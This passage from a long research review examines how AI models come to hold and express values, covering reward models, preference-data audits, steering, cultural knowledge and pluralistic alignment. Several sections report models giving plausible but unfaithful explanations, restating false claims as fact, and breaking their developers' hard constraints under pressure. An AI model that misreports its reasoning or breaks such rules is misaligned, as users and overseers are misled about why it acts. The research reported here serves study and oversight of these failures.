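DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until it fits the choices. In the example, DPO fits the model to the same pooled 66 per cent, so the model ends with the same probabilities. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes such methods as capturing equivalent preferences without the intermediate reward model. DPO therefore leaves no separate score to examine, although anyone with copies of the original and trained models can calculate one.

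### What the choices never recorded

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions.

In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need it.

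Comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Suppose mentioning the grant makes each of the wealthier 80 per cent of students 1 point worse off and each of the other 20 per cent 20 points better off. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 points. If the poorer students gain only 2 points each, the average effect is a loss of 0.4 points. The students make the same choices in both cases, so their choices can't show whether the average effect is a gain or a loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because a few people with extreme views could then decide the outcome.

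They also prove that if every pair of answers is compared equally often, a reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is in effect the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. In a hypothetical example, raters compare three replies to a grieving person: one that draws on faith, a clear secular one and a clumsy secular one. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the faith-based reply to both secular replies, the other 40 per cent prefer both secular replies to the faith-based one, and everyone prefers the clear secular reply to the clumsy one.

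| Reply | Against faith-based | Against clear secular | Against clumsy secular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-based | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clear secular | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clear secular reply gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the faith-based one. Without the clumsy secular reply, the faith-based one would have won. A developer who generates mostly secular candidates can therefore shift the ranking towards secular replies without any rater changing their mind. The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer the clumsy secular reply to the clear one, the clear reply's average would fall to 40 per cent and the faith-based reply would win.

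Siththaranjan and colleagues can detect some hidden context by training a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of their method, the text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when they mixed the two. A drop like this shows that the input lacks some information, but doesn't identify it.

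### Reading the comparisons

Researchers can also look for values in the preference data before a reward model compresses them, most simply by labelling and counting them. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF into seven categories of value and trained a program to label the rest. People who checked 500 of its labels found 84 per cent correct. Information seeking and knowledge were the most common categories in the hand-labelled sample, at 37 and 31 per cent, while justice and rights came last at 3 per cent.

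These figures mostly describe what the conversations are about. In the full dataset, the program found justice and rights in 1.76 per cent of the preferred versions and the same share of the rejected ones, so the count doesn't show what raters favoured. The two versions of each conversation differ only in the final reply, and the program read at most 128 tokens, so it may often have labelled the same text twice.

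To find out what raters favoured, we need a description that predicts their choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (*Inverse Constitutional AI*, 2024) had a language model propose principles that could explain raters' choices between pairs of answers, such as preferring the more polite answer. Their program merged similar principles, tested each one on the data and kept those that predicted the most choices correctly. They then gave these principles to a model and checked whether it reproduced choices it had not seen.

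As a hard test, they reversed all the choices in a dataset of ordinary preferences, so that a model's usual preferences would be a poor guide. GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed choices without a list and 66 per cent with one. The lists therefore contained information about the choices, though they missed a good deal.

Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 comparisons in which PRISM participants from one region had preferred a small Mistral model. They don't name the region, but the description fits PRISM's African participants, who ranked such a model unusually high. The principles suggested that these participants liked the model's short answers, so an apparent cultural difference in values may be a preference for brevity. The researchers had too few comparisons to test this explanation on unseen data, and they acknowledge that several lists of principles may fit the same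 choices equally well.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent the meaning of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other to capture how the answers differ. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then finds 32 recurring differences in each dataset, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model names each difference, another checks the name on new pairs, and a statistical model estimates how the difference affects an answer's chance of winning, after accounting for length. The table shows some of the results, including some from LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' replies.

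| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Anthropic's raters penalised compliance with harmful requests, while LMArena's visitors penalised refusals, often when the request was toxic. A developer who combines the two groups' ratings trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

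The result in the last row is easy to misread. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the requests. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters in Community Alignment place themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A reward model trained on these choices might still penalise sustainability where it is relevant, and would then have learned a value that the raters didn't hold.

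The method improves on guessing about two-thirds as much as an ordinary reward model does when predicting choices. Raters' explanations matched at least one of the differences it found in a pair 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for differences chosen at random. Reversing up to 1,000 LMArena choices in which visitors had rejected a refusal raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, which confirms that these choices affect what the model learns. But about a third of what a reward model can predict remains unexplained, and moral views could be part of it.

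Because Community Alignment records who made each choice, Movva and colleagues could also look for disagreement that pooling the choices would hide. Raters disagreed most about formatting. They generally disliked paragraphs where a list was possible, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred them. The researchers also found preferences that varied with country, gender and politics.

### Values the raters didn't supply

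Developers build a reward model by further training an existing language model, so some of the reward model's preferences may come from the original model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined ten openly available reward models by asking "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scoring every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. Some references to groups, such as "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals", received very low scores. The researchers suspect that this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If offensive text about a group is usually the rejected response in training comparisons, a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of the group.

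The follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traces part of the difference to the underlying language model. Compared with reward models built on Google's Gemma, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared, but a gap remained between these models and ones built on the Chinese model Qwen.

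Two reward models trained on the same people's choices can therefore reward different values. The result doesn't show that either model is closer to a particular culture, since Meta and Google are both American companies and the prompts were in English. Movva and colleagues also say it is unclear how far rankings of one-word answers apply to normal requests.

Audits that use longer answers or other languages also find uneven treatment. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' preferences with the opinions of different social groups. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked in a similar order of agreement across models (average rank correlation of 0.67 on American opinion questions). *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that scores are often inconsistent across languages. A Qwen-based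 reward model was most consistent when prompted in Chinese, while two built on Llama and Gemma were most consistent in English. The paper suggests that the languages in the pre-training text cause this, but comparing a few finished models can't establish it.

Reward models can also be designed to be easier to inspect. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides one into 20 parts, each specialising in certain comparisons, and reports that short descriptions fit these parts better than they fit the features from Movva and colleagues' method. One part handles requests for advice on personal, professional or academic problems, but we would still have to find out which advice it rewards.

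All of these audits require access to the data or the reward model. When Christian, Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025, no major laboratory had openly released a reward model, so their findings may not apply to the reward models behind the most widely used products.

### Principles that anyone can read

Written principles avoid part of this problem. If a company tells its model to respect family obligations but never to endorse forced marriage, anyone can read the rule and object to it. But they can't tell from the text how often the rule affects an answer, or which rule prevails when two conflict.

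A principle's effect also depends on the model that applies it. Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo the same lists of principles for the reversed choices. The principles helped GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with them.

A model trained to follow a written constitution may not follow it, even when the text is clear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests whether models choose the answers that a constitution requires. A Qwen model with the constitution in its prompt got 98.3 per cent of a sample right, so the text is clear enough to settle nearly all of the questions. Much smaller models trained to follow the constitution scored about 67 per cent. Ambiguity in the constitution can't explain much of this gap, but the gap doesn't measure what training failed to teach, because the models differ in size as well as in access to the text.

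Commercial models also break their makers' rules. *BMMS* (2026) tests whether models under pressure follow the rules that OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution treat as hard constraints. In one comparison, GPT-4o broke 41.5 per cent of the Model Spec's hard constraints and a newer model broke 31.7 per cent. Two Claude models broke fewer, 22.0 and 23.2 per cent, although Anthropic had no part in writing the Model Spec. The models' ages explain some of the difference, but the result shows that a model can comply with a document for reasons unrelated to it, such as general caution. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that the written principles produced the behaviour.

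A developer can test a principle's influence by training two models that differ only in whether the principle was included, then comparing their answers. It takes less compute to start by having a model judge the same pairs of answers with and without the principle. A rule about family duty that changes 2 of 1,000 judgements probably has little influence on training, however prominent it is in the published document. If it changes 200, the developer can read those cases to see how the model interprets "family duty".

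## Can researchers find a model's values in its internals or its stated reasons?

Preference data and written principles show what a developer tried to teach a model. To find out what the model learned, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while it answers, or they can ask it to explain its answers.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every word or word fragment has a list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use and update. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers.

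A linear probe predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. A simple way to build one is to run the model on two groups of texts, such as scenes of cruelty and scenes of bad manners, and subtract the second group's average activations from the first group's, which gives a direction. For example, if there were two numbers instead of 4,096, and the cruelty texts averaged (3, 1) and the bad-manners texts (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new text with activations (2.6, 0.4) lies 2.6 units along this direction, closer to the cruelty average of 3 than to the bad-manners average of 1, so the probe classifies it as cruelty.

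A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe could probably detect a spelling mistake in a question even if the mistake had no effect on the answer.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. One dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for each fragment of text. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label. This label is an interpretation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns in its full title that a label may describe when a feature is active rather than what it causes.

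Steering tests for causes. While the model is answering, the researcher adds a direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the text above moves from (2.6, 0.4) to (3.1, 0.4). If the answers then change as expected, and adding a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the direction can influence the answer. The model may still not normally rely on it, just as pushing a car moves it without showing how the engine works. Blocking or removing information is a better test of what the model normally uses.

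### Moral foundations as directions

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their post-trained versions. They used a little over 200 short scenes for each of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and as many that broke a social convention but no moral rule. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activations for the convention scenes from the average for that foundation's scenes to get a direction, then steered the models along it. They used sparse autoencoders on only four models, because trained autoencoders were not available for the rest.

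They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated moral from conventional material, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a moral text would outscore a conventional one about 55 per cent of the time at the low end and 69 per cent at the high end, compared with 50 per cent by chance. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each direction and model. The distinction between moral and conventional material is therefore present before post-training, but fairly faint. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. In Llama-3.1-8B the separation for care grew by 0.35, while in Qwen2.5-7B all five separations shrank.

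For the causal test, Yu and colleagues steered each model by pushing its activations by up to 20 per cent of their usual size, then gave it a questionnaire about the same foundations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose and fell almost linearly with the strength of the push. The effects were modest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reported slope of 1.42 means that the strongest push changed the score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Steering lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

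The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it sounds. For each combination, the researchers picked the layer with the steepest response among those that passed their linearity test, so the result means that at least one layer responded linearly in 68 of the combinations. Small pushes often produce linear responses in any smooth system, so the result would be more informative alongside the same count for random directions.

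Yu and colleagues also ran a harder test, checking whether steering changes answers to questions from a different theory. They steered the models from authority towards care, which should raise Schwartz's universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The changes matched the predicted direction in 76 per cent of 84 cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The cases are not independent, because some of the outcomes are averages that include others. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted.

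The researchers also steered by adding the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction. In 17 of 20 comparisons, these features changed the questionnaire score more than the original direction did. More generally, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that steering with well-labelled features works much better than an earlier study reported, though not quite as well as telling the model what to do.

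The features are harder to interpret than their effects suggest. One "care" feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to descriptions of extreme suffering. But an "authority" feature responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and a "sanctity" feature responds to text about how the body breaks down drugs. GPT-5.1 proposed these labels, and human reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of those they checked.

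A direction built from scenes of cruelty may also encode only that a text is about harm. Adding it could make a model agree more with statements about compassion by making harm more prominent, without changing how the model weighs compassion against loyalty when they conflict. The experiment shows that moral concepts inside these models can affect answers, but not that the models have stable moral priorities.

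### Knowing a custom and using it

Research on culture inside models has mostly located cultural knowledge rather than values. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) finds units, mostly in the upper layers, that respond to a culture and can be separated from those that respond to its language. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models activate a larger share of specialised units when the culture in a question matches its language. This is a correlation, so the extra activity may not be what improves the answers.

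*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models use their cultural knowledge. The researchers turned descriptions of customs in 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, which the documented custom is to set aside and open later. The researchers first named only the country and asked for advice, then added a false statement that people there open gifts immediately. The share of answers that fit the real custom fell from 58 to 18 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 63 to 16 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and from 75 to 43 per cent for Qwen-3.5-27B.

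A wrong answer here could mean that the model had not learned the custom or that the false statement overrode what it had learned. To find out which, Arif and colleagues left the false statement in the prompt but blocked the rest of the model from using it. They did this separately for customs depending on whether a model had answered correctly when given only the country.

| Answers that fit the real custom (per cent) | Llama | Gemma |
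|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone, false statement readable | 25.5 | 17.6 |
| Right from the country alone, false statement blocked | 88.9 | 85.7 |
| Wrong from the country alone, false statement readable | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Wrong from the country alone, false statement blocked | 13.9 | 25.8 |

The false statement had displaced knowledge that was still available. Much of the effect passed through a few middle layers. Blocking the statement in four of Llama's 32 layers had 73 per cent of the effect of blocking it in all of them. The models took in true statements at the same layers as false ones, so there was little sign of a separate step that checks a claim against the model's knowledge of the country.

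A probe could also predict, before the first word of an answer, whether the model would resist the false statement. Given one case where the model resisted and one where it didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 79 to 92 per cent of the time, well ahead of a probe given only the words of the prompt. The probe and blocking results support each other, but only the blocking provides evidence of cause.

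The study separates having knowledge from using it, but neither is the same as favouring a custom. A model can report that Indonesian hosts leave gifts wrapped and still tend to recommend opening them when nobody mentions Indonesia. When Arif and colleagues named no country, the models' advice fit the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. This could reflect a preference for those customs or a reasonable guess that a question in English concerns an English-speaking country.

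Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring what a model favours. They turned the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into 600 everyday choices, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and read the probability of each option directly from three small models. Steering the models along one axis of the map also moved them along the other. The two axes are also correlated in human survey data, so the models may have learned that these values tend to go together. A developer who wants a more traditional model could therefore accidentally change its answers about tolerance or trust.

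Choosing an option doesn't prove that a model favours it either, since the model may pick whatever it predicts most people would choose. The scenarios are also an imperfect measure. When 65 Vietnamese respondents answered both the survey questions and the matching scenarios, their two sets of answers agreed beyond chance on only six of the ten topics.

### Do the results carry across languages?

Yu et al. and Arif et al. worked only in English. Evidence from other languages is encouraging about knowledge but less clear about values.

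In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered "orange", but correctly answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. They tested seven models with questions about common names, cities and customs in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most models did more than 10 percentage points better when the question was in English and named the country, as in "I live in Turkey", than when it was in the local language and named no country. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small multilingual model in Bengali.

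The researchers then used activation patching to look for the layers responsible. This method copies the activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and checks whether the answer changes. Steering at those layers produced more local answers even when the prompt didn't mention the country. A steering direction built from one language worked in others, and one built from questions about names also helped with questions about cities. This suggests that the model uses a shared mechanism to fit answers to a place. But knowing which names are common in Turkey is factual knowledge, and isn't evidence of whose values a model favours.

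*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested values directly with 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages about twelve Chinese social values, such as harmony, patriotism and integrity. The same model could answer very differently depending on the language. Mistral-7B's agreement with the value-aligned action averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Yet directions built from the Chinese dilemmas also raised support for these values in the other five languages.

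A shared direction can still produce different answers, because steering adds the same push to different starting points. It is doubtful, though, that the direction is specifically Chinese. In each dilemma, one action upholds the value and the other puts personal or short-term gain first. The two actions may differ mainly in that one is decent and the other selfish, which a model could recognise in any language. Dilemmas that set harmony against another respectable value, such as frankness, would be a better test.

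All of this work needs access to a model's activations, so outsiders can do it only with open models. With a commercial product, they usually have to rely on what the model writes.

### Explaining answers with personality types

In their audit, Liu and colleagues propose the MARK framework as a remedy for poor interpretability, and describe its output as "mechanistic, personality-driven explanations". MARK simulates how a particular person would answer a survey question. According to the paper that introduced it, *Beyond Demographics*, it works in four stages:

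1. The model rates how stressful each fact about the person's life is, from 0 to 100, and writes a profile.
2. From the profile, it predicts the person's type in the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 personality types. Each type has four mental functions in a fixed order of strength.
3. The model reasons about the survey question once for each function and gives each result a weight.
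4. It reviews the reasoning, rewrites parts that seem inconsistent, and chooses an answer with a short explanation.

The table compares MARK with the best of three simpler prompts on each measure, using American respondents to the World Values Survey. One of those prompts gives the model only the person's continent, area of residence and education.

| Model | Accuracy, MARK | Accuracy, best simpler prompt | 1 − JSD (higher is better), MARK / best simpler prompt | Wasserstein distance (lower is better), MARK / best simpler prompt |
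|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | 33.69% | 26.98% | 0.435 / 0.431 | 0.089 / 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 38.11% | 36.96% | 0.488 / 0.465 | 0.083 / 0.061 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 46.98% | 31.45% | 0.520 / 0.472 | 0.056 / 0.036 |

MARK was the most accurate method on every model, but its lead with GPT-4o was about one percentage point, on a test that covered only the 20 people at the centres of the clusters. For GLM-4-Air and GPT-4o, the gains described in the paper's text do not match its table. MARK also did best on one measure of divergence, Jensen-Shannon, though its lead on GLM-4-Air was too small to be significant. On the other measure, Wasserstein distance, it did worst of all the methods with two of the three models, probably because the answers it misplaced were further from the right point on the scale.

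MARK's agreement with people's answers was low in absolute terms, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.09 and 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a smaller test with 20 Chinese respondents, a simpler prompt that included three of the person's other opinions beat MARK by about four points on GLM-4-Air.

The personality theory is a weak foundation for an explanation. *Beyond Demographics* acknowledges that the MBTI gives less repeatable results than the Big Five personality traits and is a poorer measure of what it is meant to measure. The researchers chose it because its ordered functions translate easily into steps for a program. That may be good enough for a prediction tool, but someone who reads "she answered this way because of her dominant function" will take it as a claim about how people think.

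The paper's own robustness test is more damaging. The researchers replaced the predicted personality types with random ones, and then with types that another model had chosen after seeing the person's real answers. Accuracy stayed about the same each time, at around 47 per cent for Doubao. *Beyond Demographics* presents this tolerance of errors as a strength, but it also means that predicting the type correctly added little accuracy. Changing the type may still have changed individual answers, but correct knowledge of people's personalities doesn't explain why MARK was more accurate than the simpler prompts.

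The explanations are also not mechanistic in the usual sense, because they don't describe anything inside the model. In the final stage, the model rewrites reasoning that doesn't fit, which makes the explanation more coherent but a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

### Why a sensible reason may not be the real one

A model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generates any other text. A rater in preference training can judge whether a reason is sensible but can't see whether it influenced the answer. Training can therefore make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

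*The Culture Within* shows how misleading the result can be. When given a false statement about a custom, Llama restated it as fact in 75 per cent of its answers, Gemma in 85 per cent and Qwen in 58 per cent. Each model presented its advice as the named country's custom in at least 93 per cent of answers. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement, the models mostly gave the right advice on customs they had previously got right. Someone who read a model's answer that Indonesians open gifts at once could therefore wrongly conclude that the model was misinformed about Indonesia.

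The advice depended largely on how the prompt presented the claim. Gemma resisted a false statement in 7.5 per cent of cases when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, and in 59.5 per cent when the user added a note of doubt. A more faithful explanation would have been that the claim was in the prompt and nothing there cast doubt on it. The stated reason had some connection to the answer, since the false custom did drive the advice, but it was wrong about where the custom came from.

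That experiment concerns reasons given within an answer. Many newer models write out long reasoning first, which can help produce the answer, as GPT-5.4 mini's changing stance on a medical dilemma showed. But text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. Kaplan found that even meaningless filler hid part of the change that harmful training had made to a model.

Researchers can directly test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. For example, if the model writes that family duty outweighs the person's own plans, a researcher can reverse that sentence and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same in nearly every case, the sentence probably didn't decide it. If the answer changes, the sentence matters, though earlier influences may have led the model to write it.

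### What an explanation would have to predict

An explanation of a value judgement should predict how the model answers cases that weren't used to produce it. Suppose a model advises someone to stay in their parents' home until marriage and gives family duty as the reason. If duty is the real reason, the advice should change more often when the parents encourage moving out. It shouldn't change with the person's name or the order of the options. If the explanation doesn't mention language, it should also hold when the person asks in Indonesian or Arabic. A researcher who claims to have found a direction for family duty in the model's internals should be able to predict roughly how far a given push along it will shift the answer, and show that unrelated answers don't change.

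The predictions also have to beat a simple guess. If the model advises staying in 80 of 100 new cases, always predicting "stay" is right 80 times. If predictions based on an explanation are right 85 times, the explanation has reduced the errors only from 20 to 15.

Researchers explaining a model's cultural judgement also need to establish whether the model is reporting a norm or favouring it. Three questions about the same situation would help distinguish the two: what people in Indonesia would expect, what a person in Indonesia should do, and what a person should do when the prompt names no country. A model that only reports the norm will give the Indonesian answer to the first question, and perhaps to the second. A model that favours the norm should also give that answer to the third. Researchers can then use steering to test the difference, because a direction that makes a model favour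 family duty should change its answer to the third question without changing what it reports about Indonesians. The scenarios that Arif and colleagues have released would be a good starting point.

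## Should a model answer each culture with that culture's own values?

In a country where 80 per cent of people say divorce is never justifiable, a woman might ask a model whether she should leave a violent husband. The model needs to know what people around her think, because this affects how her relatives, and perhaps a judge, will react. But that doesn't mean the model should tell her to stay, because the survey figure only describes what a population believes, and it takes a moral argument to show that a model should say the same.

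Most of the research so far describes the values models express without saying which values they should have. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) studied how GPT-3 preserved or overwrote the values in texts, and contrasts this with most alignment work of 2021, which specified the values a model should have. A poor match between a model's values and a population's is a fault only if the model ought to match that population, and "match" can mean several things.

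### Three targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, meaning one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it or that a significant part of the population accepts. Developers may exclude some of these answers, for example for safety. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population do.

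In a hypothetical country, 50 per cent of people say divorce is never justifiable, 30 per cent say it sometimes is, and 20 per cent say it always is. The three targets would require different answers to the same question.

| Target | What the model says about divorce | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three views in one reply | Leaves out a reasonable view, or treats a fringe view as equal to the rest |
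| Steerable | Gives a conservative Catholic's view if the user asks for one | Gives its usual view, or a caricature of a Catholic's |
| Distributional | Gives a single view each time: "never" in about 50 of 100 conversations, "sometimes" in 30, "always" in 20 | Gives "never" in all 100 |

An Overton model never gives just one view, so it can't reproduce the 50/30/20 split. A distributional model tells one user in five that divorce is always justifiable, without mentioning that most people there disagree. Steerability doesn't specify what the model should say when nobody requests a perspective. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may not be able to meet all three targets, and they recommend different ones for different uses. Distributional pluralism, for instance, suits simulated surveys but not customer support. They suggest that an Overton reply could also state how much support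 each view has, to avoid false balance. The user would then learn the population's split instead of getting one view at random.

Researchers use "cultural alignment" for more than one of these targets. Rystrøm and colleagues define it as reproducing a population's distribution of values, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a popular use of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) and found 29 that stated both a target and the people used as the reference. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and none checked the range of views against a particular country or subgroup.

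### A test on real dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested the distributional target on moral advice. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, could afford to pay for a brother's graduate degree but has two children and doesn't want to. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the stories in neutral terms, then discarded any that it still classified as typical of the forum, in case models had memorised the original. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma.

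They asked ten models, now mostly superseded, for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. They compared the share of people who found the conduct acceptable with the share of a model's verdicts that called it acceptable. The GPT models came closest, with an average gap of 25 percentage points. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the gap to 22 points. Models matched people well when at least nine in ten people agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the gap reached about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool.

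The gap would grow in this way for any model that usually settles on one verdict. A model that always sided with the majority would be off by 5 points when 95 per cent of people agree and by 50 points when they split evenly. Chance can explain only part of a 34-point gap. On an evenly split dilemma, even a perfect model would be off by about 10 points on average, because 32 of its verdicts would rarely divide exactly as 32 people's did.

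The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in the explanations into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of mentions by models and 5.5 per cent by people. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the main difference is that the models rarely mentioned other values. The gap was smaller within a single dilemma, where people scored 0.57 and models 0.46 on a measure of variety from 0 to 1.

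The study measures how well models fit the users of one English-language forum, so it can't compare cultures. It's also not clear that a poor score makes a model a bad adviser. To score perfectly on a dilemma that divides users evenly, a model would have to tell half the people who bring it the same story that they were right and the other half that they were wrong. An Overton reply avoids this, but people may not like it much better. When 100 participants compared replies that combined several perspectives with ordinary ones, they rated the combined replies as more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6 per cent of the time.

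### The case for local values

One argument for matching local values is self-determination. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality even if someone discovers the correct theory, because evidence and argument won't persuade everyone. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. If a system instead follows principles of justice that its society endorses, people live under rules they have accepted. For a related reason, OpenAI does not train its models to obey or refuse instructions based on the company's own view of what is good for society. It says that doing so would mean judging morality for everyone.

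Fitting the local culture also makes a model more useful. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. For example, someone planning a wedding with two sets of devout grandparents needs advice that takes the grandparents' expectations seriously.

Another concern is that one culture could dominate the rest. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, object that a few Western developers decide what counts as harm, humour or a threat in languages such as Kannada and Amharic. They defend "semantic sovereignty", a community's right and ability to have its language, culture and values represented accurately and fairly. Some regions are building their own models. Levy Daniel (2026), in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, describes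 Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre launched in February 2026 with backing from 65 institutions in 15 countries.

Governments can use the same arguments for their own ends. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates, which hoped that it would follow the monarchy's political line. *Культурная прошивка* ("Cultural Firmware"), a 2026 column in the newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the Russian government plans to set guidelines for national models based on a presidential decree that lists values such as patriotism, collectivism and a strong family. A decree is not evidence of what Russians value. The argument from self-determination supports letting a people choose, so it applies to a government's choice only if the government speaks for them.

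### Objections and replies

Even when local values are the people's own, a majority can use them to oppress a minority. If most people in a country condemn homosexuality and a model repeats their view, a gay teenager who asks it for advice in private will hear the same condemnation. Gabriel notes that people have preferences about how others live, and that automatically counting these preferences can restrict other people's freedom.

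But matching a society doesn't have to mean following its majority. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" of local people who rate each possible reply, and a formula that combines their ratings *j*:

score = (average of *j*^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The formula is the ordinary average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1. A higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied people. Suppose nine of ten jurors rate reply A at 8 and one rates it at 1, while all ten rate reply B at 6.

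| α | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6 |

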